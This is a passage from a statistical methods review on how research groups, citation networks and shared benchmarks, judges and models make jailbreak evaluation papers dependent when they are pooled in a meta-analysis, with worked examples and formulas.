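4. Measure how much of τ² the groups explain by using group as a moderator in a meta-regression. Small groups can explain a lot by chance, so shuffle the results among the groups 1,000 times, keeping the number and sizes of the groups the same, and see how often the shuffled groups explain as much as the real ones.
5. Fit a three-level model with the communities as groups, and compare its estimate with the ordinary one.

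Moulin and Amaral also compared each group's average with the average of all the other results, and corrected for the number of comparisons.

| Topic of meta-analysis | Papers | Groups | Most results from one group | Groups that differed from the rest | Change with a level for groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye-movement therapy for post-traumatic stress | 22 | 16 | 3 | 1 | Almost none |
| Homeopathy | 51 | 40 | 3 | 3 | Almost none |
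| Fear memories in rodents | 10 | 6 | 15 | 4 | Estimate changed twofold |
| A blood protein in bipolar disorder | 32 | 21 | 10 | 5 | Estimate changed slightly, interval widened |

The two meta-analyses with large groups both changed. In the two where nothing changed, no group supplied more than three results and most supplied one. Groups that small can't inflate the variance much even if their papers agree closely, so these two cases provide little evidence about how strong the correlation is.

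The change in the rodent studies is the largest, but it comes from ten papers by six groups. Moulin and Amaral found that which paper a result came from also explained much of the variation, though somewhat less than which group did the work. With so few papers per group, that split is very uncertain. They also chose the four meta-analyses partly because the data were available, so we can't estimate how often groups matter from the fact that they mattered in two of the four.

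Rieck, Mupepele and Dormann (2026), in *Authorship network bias in meta-analysis*, looked at nine meta-analyses, including the same four. Their method gives every pair of papers a distance instead of sorting papers into groups. The distance is 1 if the papers share an author, 2 if they are connected only through a third paper, and so on. The method can also use the proportion of authors that two papers share. If results become less alike as the distance grows, authorship probably matters, and the analyst can add the distances to the random-effects model. Evolutionary biologists use a similar method when they pool results from related species.

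Accounting for authorship moved the estimates by between 0 and 0.25 and changed no conclusion. Rieck and colleagues say the bias appears "small and rare", but note that they examined only nine cases. They obtained similar results with the three-level approach for the four meta-analyses above. These small shifts can be consistent with the twofold change in the rodent studies if the smaller rodent estimate was 0.25 or less, since doubling it would then move it by no more than 0.25.

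This result is only partly reassuring for AI safety. In simulations by Rieck and colleagues, authorship distorted the pooled result most when groups differed a lot and many papers were connected. The real networks had very few connections between papers, but jailbreak papers may well be more connected. The problem can also be serious even if it is rare. Rieck and colleagues cite research on hydroxyethyl starch, a fluid given to critically ill patients, where results from a single group had obscured the overall effect.

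### Four rules for drawing the groups

Someone pooling jailbreak papers has to decide what counts as a group before fitting a three-level model. A small invented network of nine papers shows how much this decision matters. Each paper has three authors, with the senior author listed last.

| Paper | Authors | Senior author's institution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, P | University |
| 2 | A, C, P | University |
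| 3 | B, C, P | University |
| 4 | C, D, Q | University |
| 5 | D, E, Q | University |
| 6 | D, E, Q | University |
| 7 | E, F, R | Company |
| 8 | F, G, R | Company |
| 9 | F, G, R | Company |

Most people would see three teams here, led by P, Q and R. Author C spent some time with the second team, and author E later moved to the third. Under the any-shared-author rule, these two people join all nine papers into one group. That group includes both Paper 1 and Paper 9, although they share no authors and no author of one has worked with an author of the other.

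The next table shows the groups under each rule. The last column uses an assumed within-group correlation of 0.5 for every rule, to show how much the choice of rule could matter.

| Rule | Groups | Effective number of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Any shared author | One group of 9 | 1.8 |
| Communities | Three groups of 3 | 4.5 |
| Senior author | Three groups of 3 | 4.5 |
| Institution | Groups of 6 and 3 | 3.0 |

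In practice, the correlation would be lower in wider groups, because they contain papers that have little to do with each other. But with only one group, the analyst can't estimate the between-group variance, because there is no other group to compare it with.

Chaining gets worse quickly as a field becomes more collaborative. Suppose a field has 50 teams, and shared authors link pairs of teams at random. If each team has c links on average, the share S of teams in the largest cluster is approximately the solution of

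S = 1 − e^(−cS).

When c, the average number of links per team, is below 1, the only solution is zero, so the clusters stay small. At an average of 1.5 links, the largest cluster contains about 58% of the teams. At two links it contains 80%, and at three links 94%. A few internships and joint papers per team would therefore merge most of the field into one cluster. Real collaborations are less random than this, and teams that mostly work with their neighbours form a large cluster less easily, but one still forms as they add more links.

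Defect prediction was sparse enough to avoid this problem, with no group larger than ten researchers. Groups can be much larger in other literatures. *Enriching meta-analyses through scoping review, bibliometrics, and alternative impact metrics* (Yang, Lagisz and Nakagawa, 2023) mapped the researchers who studied how artificial light at night affects animals' physiology. It found nearly 90 clusters with an average of six authors, but the largest had 58, which seems too many to be one team with one way of working.

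Groups that are too wide can also hide the correlation they are meant to capture. In the twelve-paper example, six papers from one group found cuts of 38 to 48 points. Suppose the papers that found cuts of 5 and 15 points each have one author who also worked with that group. The any-shared-author rule then puts all eight papers in one group, even though their cuts range from 5 to 48 points. The estimated between-group variance drops to zero, and the pooled cut returns from 23.7 to 31.5 points, the same as if the analyst had ignored groups. If the two added papers had instead been ones that found cuts of 25 and 30 points, the pooled cut would have been about 22.

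A simple fix is to require two shared authors instead of one. In the nine-paper network, this gives the same three groups as the senior-author rule. It works less well for papers with dozens of authors, since two such papers can easily share two people who had little influence on either.

Communities avoid most chaining because the Louvain method cuts the network where links are sparse. But the result depends on which papers are in the network. Moulin and Amaral built author networks for a wider set of rodent studies in several ways. They got 14 clusters from papers within the meta-analyses and 11 after adding other collaborations that they had checked by hand. An automatic search by surname and initials gave nine, because it confused people with the same name. Such mix-ups are a particular risk in machine learning, where many authors share a surname and initial.

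The senior-author rule is easy to apply and fits academic labs, where the last author often sets the methods. It works less well when a paper has two senior authors, lists its authors alphabetically or comes from a company team. It also doesn't account for researchers who take their judge and code with them when they leave a group. For example, the first paper that author E wrote after joining the company might have more in common with Paper 6 than with Paper 9.

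Institution is the weakest of the four rules. A large university or company can contain teams that never speak to each other, and many papers list several institutions. The grouping also depends on whose affiliation the analyst counts. Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Whose fairness?*, studied 692 papers on bias in AI. Among the leading institutions in general fairness research, Google had the largest share, at 18.6%, when they counted all authors, but 9.6% when they counted only first authors.

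For a few dozen papers, the best approach is probably to draw the communities, check them by hand against the shared code and judges described in the papers, and then repeat the analysis with the senior-author rule. The choice of grouping doesn't matter if the pooled estimate barely changes, but if it changes a lot, readers need to see both estimates. The analyst should settle on the rules before looking at the results because, as the twelve-paper example shows, it would be easy to choose groups that give a preferred answer.

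### How concentrated is AI safety research?

The largest study of co-authorship in the field is Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). They collected papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords and a language model to select those on AI safety or AI ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors, divided almost equally between the two subjects.

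Roytburg and Miller asked whether safety and ethics researchers work together and found that they mostly don't. Among authors with at least two papers, 83% of co-author links joined people from the same side. About 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two sides. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of links within one side rose to 91%.

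Only 22% of authors had more than one paper in the collection, and only they can link papers together, so any chaining would come from them. If a few very active people provide most of the links between teams, as they do between safety and ethics, an any-shared-author rule would depend heavily on those few. The figures don't show how many groups safety research has or how large they are, and the study leaves out preprints, where a good deal of jailbreak research first appears.

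Shrestha and colleagues directly measured how concentrated research is among institutions, though they studied research on bias rather than safety. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every institution contributes equally and close to 1 if a single institution contributes nearly everything. It was 0.59 across 703 institutions when they counted all authors and 0.39 across 369 institutions when they counted first authors. They infer that leadership is spread more widely than participation.

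That inference is doubtful because the second figure leaves out the 334 institutions that had no first author. Including them as zeros would raise the figure to about 0.68, so leadership would look more concentrated than participation.

The breakdown by topic is more useful to a meta-analyst. The smallest of the five topics, bias in graph-based methods, had 38 papers, and two universities, Virginia and Oxford, accounted for 90% of the contributions from leading institutions. A meta-analysis usually covers a topic at least that narrow, such as a single defence, so the papers it pools may come mainly from one or two teams even when the whole field looks diverse.

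Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which results from centralised communities, whose papers share authors and use similar protocols, were less likely to replicate than results from many independent groups. Concentration doesn't necessarily lead to dependence, though, since a dominant group could in principle report results as varied as anyone else's.

### What correlation should a safety researcher assume?

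The most relevant evidence from jailbreak research is indirect. When Fang and colleagues rebuilt published attacks, their results typically differed from the published ones by about as much as chance alone could produce. If skill or undocumented tricks caused groups to get very different results, the gaps should have been larger. However, the one-sided revisions during rebuilding will have hidden some of the differences.

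This suggests that the group effect in jailbreak papers comes mostly from choices that another team can copy, such as the judge, the number of attempts and the prompts. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues argued something similar about defect prediction. If so, a meta-analyst could account for these choices by including them as moderators. But papers often don't report them, and the effects of unreported choices remain part of the group effect.

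A better estimate would require several groups to test the same attacks on the same models, each using its usual methods. Shepperd and colleagues recommended such joint studies for defect prediction, along with blind analysis, in which researchers analyse results without knowing which method produced them. If each group tested several attacks, researchers could separate its general leniency from its skill with its own attack.

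Until someone runs such a study, any single value for the within-group correlation is a guess, so it is more honest to report a range. Values from 0.1 to 0.3 match the two readings of the defect-prediction data. With the twelve papers in their original groups, these values give a pooled cut of about 29 to 27 points. The analyst should also try higher values if the papers come from a group known to reuse its judge and prompts, since nothing in the defect-prediction data rules out higher values for jailbreaks.

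## Do papers that cite the same work give dependent results?

Citations link almost all the papers in a field, while shared authors link only some. Jailbreak papers tend to cite the same early attacks, the same public lists of prompts and one another. One could argue from this that they shouldn't be pooled at all. If a citation shows that one paper influenced another, and papers that influence each other don't give independent results, then hardly any two jailbreak papers are independent. Every pooled standard error would be wrong, and analysts should stop assuming independence.

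Papers that cite the same work don't necessarily give dependent results, because a paper can influence another without affecting its results. Pooling only requires that the papers' sampling errors and study effects be uncorrelated, and a shared citation doesn't by itself create a correlation in either. It may indicate that something else, such as a shared judge, affected both measurements. Citation links are therefore a good reason to look for shared causes, but if nobody can find one, the links alone don't justify dropping the assumption of independence.

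If the analyst drops the assumption of independence and lets the correlations take any value, the twelve papers in the earlier example might all be perfectly correlated, and their average would be no more precise than a single paper's result. The standard error would be 13.7 points instead of 3.9, and the 95% interval would run from about 5 to 58 points. To get a narrower interval, the analyst has to decide which papers are correlated and roughly how strongly.

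### What one paper takes from another

A paper may cite an earlier one because it reuses the earlier paper's code or judge. The reuse makes their study effects correlated. Suppose the judges in use differ in leniency with a standard deviation of 8 points (a variance of 64). Two papers with the same judge then have a covariance of 64. If each result has a total variance of 187, as in the twelve-paper example, the correlation is 0.34. This holds whether or not either paper cites the other, and a paper that cites the judge but scores its responses another way doesn't share the correlation. If every paper uses the same judge, pooling can't average out the judge's errors. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) makes this point about studies with a common flaw, where pooling adds precision around a biased value.

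Papers that copy the same baseline number give dependent results. Suppose ten papers test a defence, and each copies the undefended attack success rate (ASR) from the same earlier paper instead of measuring it again. The robustness gain in paper i is b − d_i, where b is the copied rate and d_i is the defended rate, so any sampling error in b affects all ten gains. If b is 60%, the defended rates are about 40%, and each rate comes from 100 separate prompts, both b and d_i have a sampling variance of 24. Any two gains then have a covariance of 24 and a correlation of 0.5. Leaving aside differences between true effects, the average gain has a variance of 24 + 24/10, or 26.4, and a standard error of 5.1 points, compared with 2.2 points under the ordinary formula, which assumes independent gains.

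When two papers copy the same number from earlier work, the analyst can correct for the dependence exactly, because the covariance between their results is the variance of the copied number. Medical trials that compare several drugs with one control group have the same structure.

Copying matters even more if the analyst wants to pool the undefended ASRs themselves, because the ten papers contain only one measurement. *Alternative metrics in scientometrics* (2014) warns that a meta-analysis gives too much weight to cases it counts more than once. When there are many analyses of a single dataset, a method developed by Bartoš and colleagues uses the information in the data at most once. A copied baseline doesn't require this method, because the analyst can simply delete the nine copies.

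Many citations only provide context, so sharing them doesn't make papers' results more correlated. *Relational hyperevent models for the coevolution of coauthoring and citation networks* (2023) found that a paper's references tend to overlap with those of the papers it cites. Shared citations can therefore accumulate without any shared methods.

References to methods are probably a better sign of shared causes than references to background. *Network Analysis in Communication Research* (2026) examined 2,103 records and found that pairs of method references appeared together 1.36 times as often as their popularity would predict, while method and theory references appeared together only 0.82 times as often as predicted. This suggests that researchers draw on a common set of methods, but the data cover only citations, and researchers can cite a method without using it.

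Papers that cite one another can also have correlated results without any shared cause. Suppose a new attack is published only if its ASR is higher than that of the earlier attack its paper cites. If two independent results come from the same normal distribution, keeping only the pairs in which the later result is higher produces a correlation of 0.47. Selective publication also raises the pooled mean, and correcting the standard error can't fix that.

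### Do papers with similar references report similar results?

Reference overlap measures how similar two papers' reference lists are. The Jaccard coefficient divides the number of shared references by the number of distinct references across both lists. If papers with 40 and 50 references share 10, the overlap is 10/80, or 0.125. Cosine similarity instead divides the number of shared references by the square root of the product of the two lists' lengths, which gives 10/√2,000, or 0.22.

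The most direct test of whether overlap predicts similar results comes from urban economics. Cottineau (2022), in *What do analyses of city size distributions have in common?*, studied research on Zipf's law for cities. Under the strict form of this law, a country's largest city has twice the population of the second largest, three times that of the third, and so on. Researchers estimate an exponent that equals 1 if the law holds exactly and is higher if city sizes are more unequal.

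Cottineau collected 66 articles and measured how similar each pair of articles was in wording, references and the disciplines of the journals they cited. The first analysis modelled how close the two articles' average exponents were, and the second used the spread of exponents within each article. The table gives coefficients from the full models, with standard errors in brackets. All variables are in standard deviations, and the models also include the number of estimates per article and some interactions.

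| Similarity in | Effect on similarity of mean exponent | Effect on similarity of spread |
|---|---|---|
| References | 0.069 (0.024) | −0.006 (0.024) |
| Wording | 0.050 (0.023) | 0.116 (0.023) |
| Disciplines cited | 0.015 (0.024) | −0.009 (0.024) |
| Countries studied | 0.063 (0.023) | −0.078 (0.022) |
| Decades studied | −0.123 (0.023) | −0.076 (0.023) |
| Share of variance explained by full model | 3.0% | 5.5% |

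Articles with similar references reported slightly more similar averages. The coefficient for reference overlap is about as large as the one for studying the same countries. But the full model explains only 3% of the variation between pairs, and reference overlap alone explains 0.4%.

Even strong clustering explains very little of the variation between pairs, so these percentages don't show that dependence is negligible. For example, if 64 papers come from 16 groups of four, with a within-group correlation of 0.5, clustering multiplies the variance of the pooled mean by 2.5. Yet only 96 of the 2,016 possible pairs come from the same group, and the gap between any two results depends heavily on chance. If the results are normally distributed, belonging to the same group explains 0.7% of the variation in those gaps. Cottineau's 0.4% could therefore reflect dependence that matters for a pooled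 estimate.

The result could also be due to chance, because the standard errors in the table are probably too small. The regressions use 2,016 pairs, the number that 64 articles form, so each article appears in 63 pairs. Three articles report unusually high average exponents of 1.45, 1.73 and 1.91. At least one of these three appears in 186 of the pairs, and an ordinary regression treats those pairs as independent.

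Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, give a formula that allows for this. With a single predictor, the estimated variance of its coefficient is

[Σx_d²e_d² + Σx_d x_d′ e_d e_d′]/(Σx_d²)².

Here d is a pair of articles, x_d is its reference overlap minus the average overlap, and e_d is its residual, the part of the outcome the regression doesn't explain. The first sum, over all pairs, is the usual allowance for residuals of unequal size. The second adds a term for every two pairs that share an article. With 64 articles, each pair shares an article with 124 others, so even small correlations between residuals add up.

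A rough calculation shows how much this could matter to Cottineau's result. If the articles' results are independent and normally distributed, the gaps for two pairs that share an article have a correlation of 0.22. Reference overlap is probably correlated across such pairs too, since an article with a conventional reference list overlaps with many others. If that correlation is 0.1, the variance of the coefficient is about 1 + 124 × 0.22 × 0.1, or 3.7, times the value from the ordinary formula. The standard error rises from 0.024 to about 0.046, and the coefficient of 0.069 is no longer statistically significant. Even a correlation of 0.05 in reference overlap would be enough to remove significance. The calculation ignores the other variables in the model, so it is only a guide.

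In simulations by Aronow and colleagues, standard errors that ignored shared members were far too small, while their formula worked well with about 50 to 100 units. Cottineau's data would have enough units, but a meta-analysis of twelve jailbreak papers would not.

### How a permutation test helps

A permutation test avoids the need for a formula. *Statistical Inference in Political Networks Research* (2017) describes the version for pairs, called the quadratic assignment procedure. For Cottineau's question, it would work like this:

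1. Estimate the coefficient for reference overlap from the real data.
2. Shuffle the average exponents among the 64 articles, leaving the reference lists where they are, and recalculate all 2,016 gaps.
3. Estimate the coefficient again, and repeat the shuffle several thousand times.
4. Count how often a shuffled coefficient is at least as large as the real one. That share is the p-value.

Every shuffled data set still contains the three extreme articles, and each still appears in 63 pairs, so the shuffled coefficients vary as much as they should when pairs share articles. Shuffling the 2,016 gaps directly would remove the dependence between pairs that share an article and give the same false confidence as an ordinary regression.

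Control variables complicate the test. Double semi-partialling handles them by removing the part of reference overlap that the controls predict, then shuffling what remains. *Permutation tests for Poisson network regression* (2026) points out that such a test can be exact for a strong null hypothesis (roughly, that overlap has nothing to do with the results) but only approximate for the weaker hypothesis that the coefficient on overlap is zero. Researchers usually want to test the weaker hypothesis.

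A permutation test also can't show whether citations cause the similarity. In *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, Guillot and Rousset (2011) simulated two unrelated variables that both varied smoothly across a map, as rainfall and altitude might. With 50 sites and the strongest spatial pattern, permutation tests at the 5% level found a false association 25% to 40% of the time. With 200 sites, the rate reached 55%. Shuffling destroys the smooth pattern in one variable, so the test compares the real data with data that lack it. Controlling for the distance between sites did not solve the problem.

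Publication date could cause the same problem as geographic location. If reference lists and results both change gradually over the years, papers from the same period will be similar in both, even if neither affects the other. Guillot and Rousset show that the simple test is still valid for checking whether a single variable has any pattern across fixed positions. A meta-analyst could therefore use it to see whether results follow the citation network, but it would not show why.

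Cottineau gives good reasons to expect this kind of confounding. The clusters of articles with similar references corresponded to publication date, shared authorship and discipline. The regression controls for the decades an article studied, but not for when it was published or who wrote it. Some of the apparent effect of references could therefore be an effect of authors.

The same problem arises in biomedical research. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) checked published claims that a drug raises or lowers a gene's activity against a large set of automated experiments. For 2,493 claims with at least two published findings, they calculated how much the papers overlapped in authors, methods and references. When they considered references alone, the odds of replication were 5.5 times as high for claims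 with the least overlap as for those with the most.

In the joint model, however, the number of supporting findings and the dominance of a few authors largely accounted for this difference. *Detecting signal from science* (2020) cites the work as showing that shared authors, methods or references "decrease the replicability" of a claim, but the joint model doesn't support that for shared references. Replication and correlation are also different outcomes, since papers can agree because they share an error or because they are right.

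*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) examined reuse rather than citation, by re-estimating claims from finance papers that used the same natural experiments (events that affect some firms and not others). For every ten earlier papers on the same experiment, the share of re-estimates with the same sign as the published result was 2.9 percentage points lower. Later papers on a popular experiment may therefore be slightly less robust, but this doesn't show how strongly their results are correlated. Nobody seems to have tested whether jailbreak papers with overlapping references report similar attack success rates.

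### When results determine the citations

Results can also affect citations, if researchers prefer to cite papers that agree with them. Trinquart, Johns and Galea (2016), in *Why do we think we know what we know?*, studied 269 reports on whether cutting salt intake benefits the population. The odds that one report cited another were 1.51 times as high when both reached the same conclusion (95% interval 1.38 to 1.65).

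If researchers tend to cite papers whose results agree with their own, an analyst who uses citation clusters as groups would be misled. Suppose the twelve jailbreak papers are independent, but the six that found cuts of 38 to 48 points cite one another because they agree. If the analyst treats these six as one group, the three-level model will estimate a within-group correlation of 0.84 and lower the pooled cut from 31.5 to 23.7 points. The whole correction would be a mistake, because the researchers chose their citations after seeing the results.

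The salt study may overstate how often experimental papers favor citing work that agrees with them. Two thirds of the reports were comments, letters or reviews, whose authors can choose references to support a position. The statistical model adjusted for publication year, type of report and journal prominence, but not for shared authors. People on opposite sides rarely wrote together, so some of the preference for agreement may be researchers citing themselves. By contrast, *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* found that agreement between articles on swimming and childhood asthma had little effect on whether one cited the other.

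Reviews are a special case, because their evidence consists of the studies they cite. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* attributes a disagreement about low-fat diets to reviewers choosing different sources, rather than reading the same ones differently. In the salt literature, systematic reviews that supported salt reduction included 44% of the supportive studies on average, while other reviews included 23%. Two reviews with the same references can hardly be independent. A jailbreak paper gets its attack success rate from running prompts, so we can infer much less about its result from its reference list.

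### Putting the network into the model

An analyst who still suspects that results follow a network can include the network in the random-effects model. Bocci, Caloffi and colleagues (2020) did this in *Evaluating Public Supports to the Investment Activities of Business Firms*, using 1,066 estimates from 50 Italian studies of subsidies, loans and tax credits for companies. The outcome was whether an estimate was positive and statistically significant, and 32% were.

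Bocci and colleagues used a network of shared authors, not citations, but the same model works for either. The studies had 74 authors, of whom 22 had signed more than one study and one had signed twelve. An earlier study could influence a later one with a common author, and studies from about the same time could influence each other. The model for the study effects is

v = ρWv + u.

Here v is the list of study effects and u contains independent random terms, one for each study. W is a table of weights, with a row for each study showing how much each of the others influences it, and the weights in a row add up to 1. The network autocorrelation, ρ, measures the strength of that influence. If ρ is 0, the study effects are independent. Solving for v gives

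v = (I − ρW)⁻¹u,

where I is the identity matrix. Influence therefore passes along chains, so a study can be correlated with another that has no direct link to it.

Bocci and colleagues estimated ρ at 0.081, with a standard error of 0.377, and concluded that independence between studies "seems plausible". It does, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.66 to 0.82, nearly three quarters of the range from −1 to 1, so most other values of ρ are plausible too. An estimate would have had to exceed 0.74 to be statistically significant. When Bocci and colleagues required stronger evidence before counting an effect as positive, the estimate was 0.253 and the interval ran from −0.47 to 0.98.

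Including the network in the model also raised the standard errors. The standard error for whether a programme supported general investment or research, which is constant within each study, rose from 0.570 to 0.754. The standard error for whether the programme directly targeted the outcome, which often varies within a study, rose only from 0.265 to 0.290. A test that fails to detect the network is therefore a weak reason to leave it out, especially when the analyst is interested in differences between studies.

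### A network of four jailbreak papers

For jailbreak papers, the analyst could build W from reference overlap. In an invented example, four papers have 42 references each. Papers A and B share 14 references, as do C and D. Every other pair shares four. The Jaccard coefficient is 14/70, or 0.20, for those first two pairs and 4/80, or 0.05, for the rest. Each paper's three coefficients add up to 0.30, and dividing each coefficient by that total gives the weights.

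| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.67 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.67 |
| D | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0 |

The next table shows what different values of ρ would imply, including the estimate from the Italian studies and both ends of its interval. It assumes each paper has enough prompts to make sampling error negligible.

| ρ | Correlation between A and B | Correlation between A and C | Effective number of papers |
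|---|---|---|---|
| −0.66 | −0.72 | −0.04 | 20.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 3.4 |
| 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 1.6 |
| 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.1 |

The four papers provide barely more information than one independent paper at one end of the interval, and as much as 20 independent papers at the other, where their errors largely cancel out. An analyst who knows only that ρ lies in this interval knows almost nothing about the precision of the pooled mean.

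The table also shows a weakness of this way of building W. When ρ is 0.50, papers A and C have a correlation of 0.39 although they share only four references. Dividing by the row total removes the overall level of overlap, so the weights would be the same if every overlap were a tenth as large. If a paper overlapped only slightly with one other paper and with no others, that overlap would still get a weight of 1. The distance method that Rieck and colleagues applied to authorship could use reference overlap without dividing by the row total.

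### Networks and misleading moderators

In *Network Dependence Can Lead to Spurious Associations and Invalid Inference*, Lee and Ogburn (2019) use simulated networks of 200 people to demonstrate two problems that network dependence causes. In their first set of simulations, each person's outcome depended partly on their contacts' outcomes. The average outcome remained unbiased, but ordinary standard errors became too small. With the strongest dependence, the estimated standard error was 0.046 and the true one was 0.090.

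Dependence can also produce false associations. Lee and Ogburn gave each person two unrelated characteristics that spread through the same network, then regressed one on the other. As dependence increased, the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true coefficient, zero, fell from 94.8% to 71.0%. The estimates were unbiased but often far from zero.

If one coin toss decides whether a series of numbers steadily rises or falls, and a second toss decides the same for another series, the two series are independent. Yet in any single data set they will look strongly associated, either positively or negatively. It would take many separate data sets to show that the direction of the association is random.

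The equivalent in AI safety would be a meta-regression in which both the moderator and the results follow the citation network. Suppose the use of a language-model judge and the choice of attack settings both spread from cited papers to the papers that cite them. The judge could then appear to change the ASR even if it had no effect. Lee and Ogburn note that chance associations like this generally average out when data fall into many separate clusters, but this averaging can't be relied on in a single connected network.

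To check for dependence, they use Moran's I, a statistic first developed for maps:

I = [ΣΣw_ij(y_i − ȳ)(y_j − ȳ)]/[S₀Σ(y_i − ȳ)²/n]

Here w_ij are the weights from W, S₀ is their total, and ȳ is the average of the n results. The statistic is high when strongly linked papers have results on the same side of the average. If papers A, B, C and D report robustness gains of 46, 42, 24 and 20 points, I is 0.30, while for four independent papers it would average −0.33.

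The observed I of 0.30 is weak evidence that linked papers give dependent results. The four results can be assigned to the four papers in 24 ways, of which eight give an I of 0.30, eight give −0.63 and eight give −0.67. The p-value is therefore 8/24, or about 0.33, even though the linked papers agree as closely as these results allow. With eight papers in four such pairs, the smallest possible p-value would be just under 0.01.

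The test has more power in larger networks, but it can still miss dependence that matters. In the simulations of the average outcome, its detection rate reached almost 90% only when fewer than 70% of the confidence intervals contained the true value. Lee and Ogburn therefore advise against treating a non-significant result as evidence of independence.

### What reference overlap measures by accident

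Publication date is the most obvious confounder. A paper can't cite work that doesn't exist yet, so papers from the same year have more references available to share. Suppose A and B appeared in 2024 with an average gain of 44 points, and C and D appeared in 2026 with an average gain of 22. The gain might be smaller in 2026 because newer models had lower undefended ASRs, leaving the defence less to remove, or because the later papers followed different sources. The reference lists and the dates divide the papers in the same way, so no analysis of these four can separate the two explanations.

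A shared benchmark, or public test set, causes the opposite problem. Papers that use the same prompts usually cite their source, but that is only one reference among dozens. If two papers with 42 references each share only the benchmark, their overlap is 1/83, or 0.012. Another pair with 42 references each might share 14 background references and no test materials, giving an overlap of 0.20. A W built from these numbers would link the second pair far more closely, although only the first has a known reason for correlated results.

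Errors in citation databases add further noise. *Multiplex coupling* (2026) notes that Scopus records the same cited work in many forms, and that OpenAlex lacks references for many documents. If half of the 14 references that A and B share failed to match, their overlap would fall from 0.20 to 0.09. In three collections, one on explainable AI, the study also found little agreement between clusters based on references and clusters based on topics. Papers in one reference cluster may therefore cover quite different topics.

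Yang and colleagues use shared references to map which countries dominate a body of evidence, but the statistical correction they suggest groups papers by author and country. For jailbreak papers, citations are most useful for deciding what to read. If one paper cites another, or both cite the same benchmark or attack, the analyst can check their methods, record whether they used the same prompts, judge, code or baseline number, and enter those records directly into the statistical model. If two papers share 14 background references and nothing else, every entry would be zero, and the model would treat their results as independent.

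## What if different groups use the same prompts, models and judges?

Clustering by research group doesn't account for crossed dependence, which is correlation between results from different groups. Two groups with no authors or references in common can get correlated results if they test the same prompts on the same model.

Suppose groups P and Q each publish two papers, one using the prompts in AdvBench and one using those in HarmBench, another public test set. P's two papers are correlated because they share P's code and judge. P's AdvBench paper is also correlated with Q's AdvBench paper because they share prompts. A three-level model that clusters papers by research group accounts for the shared code and judge but treats the sampling errors of P and Q as unrelated. Clustering by prompt list accounts for the shared prompts but treats the sampling errors of P's two papers as unrelated.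 Putting all the linked papers together leaves a single cluster. Crossed random effects and two-way clustering are designed to account for both links.

### How often do papers share test materials?

*GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 37 jailbreak methods from highly cited papers or leading conferences. At least 23 of the papers tested their method on AdvBench or part of it, while only a few used HarmBench or JailbreakBench, a list of 100 requests. At least 16 used the same keyword rule as a judge, sometimes alongside another judge. Huang and colleagues suspect that researchers copy the usual set-up to make new results comparable with old ones.

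Most of those methods date from 2023 and 2024, but researchers have kept reusing the same prompts. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 papers on attacking language models and found that AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, was the most reused dataset. In a narrower survey, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), nine papers used AdvBench, three used HarmBench and two used JailbreakBench.

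Many papers use the same 50 prompts from AdvBench. *Graph of Attacks* (2025) chose this subset partly because two earlier attacks had used it and because the full list contains many duplicates. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) used a 50-prompt subset for most of its main experiments. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) chose the JailbreakBench list instead because it was compact and, again, because earlier papers had widely adopted it.

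Prompt lists with different names can also overlap. The 200 questions in *GuidedBench* are mostly revised versions of questions from six older lists, including AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. Hong and colleagues drew their 100 test prompts from HarmBench, JailbreakBench and a third source. An analyst therefore has to compare the prompts themselves, not just the names of the lists.

Some target models also appear in several papers. Huang and colleagues, Fang and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and Hong and colleagues all used an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama 3 or 3.1 series. All but Hong and colleagues also used GPT-3.5 Turbo.

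Reuse may be less common outside jailbreak research. *SafetyPrompts* (2024) found that the publications accompanying new models varied considerably in which safety datasets they used. But the open datasets they used most all dated from 2020 or 2022, even though more than two thirds of the datasets in the review had appeared in 2023 or later.

### Why more papers stop helping

Suppose k papers each report a result with variance v, and every pair of results has the same correlation, r. The covariance of any pair is then rv. The variance of the average adds up the k variances and the k(k − 1) covariances (each pair counts twice) and divides by k²:

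Var(ȳ) = [kv + k(k − 1)rv]/k² = v[(1 − r)/k + r]

The first part, (1 − r)/k, shrinks as papers accumulate, but the second doesn't depend on k, so the variance can never fall below rv.

Suppose 16 papers each find an attack success rate (ASR) of 50% on 100 prompts. Each has a standard error of 5 points, so v is 25. If every paper used its own prompts, the pooled standard error would be 5/√16, or 1.25 points. If they all used the same prompts and r were 0.6, the pooled variance would be 25 × (0.4/16 + 0.6), or 15.6, and the standard error would be 3.95 points. The 95% interval would widen from about 48–52% to 42–58%.

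| Papers | Standard error, separate prompts (r = 0) | Shared prompts, r = 0.3 | Shared prompts, r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 3.45 | 4.18 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 2.93 | 3.95 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 2.77 | 3.89 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.74 | 3.87 |

With r at 0.6, the 16 papers are worth 1.6 independent ones, and no number of papers could be worth more than 1.7.

An error that all the papers share doesn't show up in the spread of the results, because it moves every result by the same amount. The variance between the 16 results would average 10, although their standard errors imply 25, and Q would average 6 instead of 15. The analyst would usually estimate τ² and I² as zero and might well take the close agreement as a reason for confidence.

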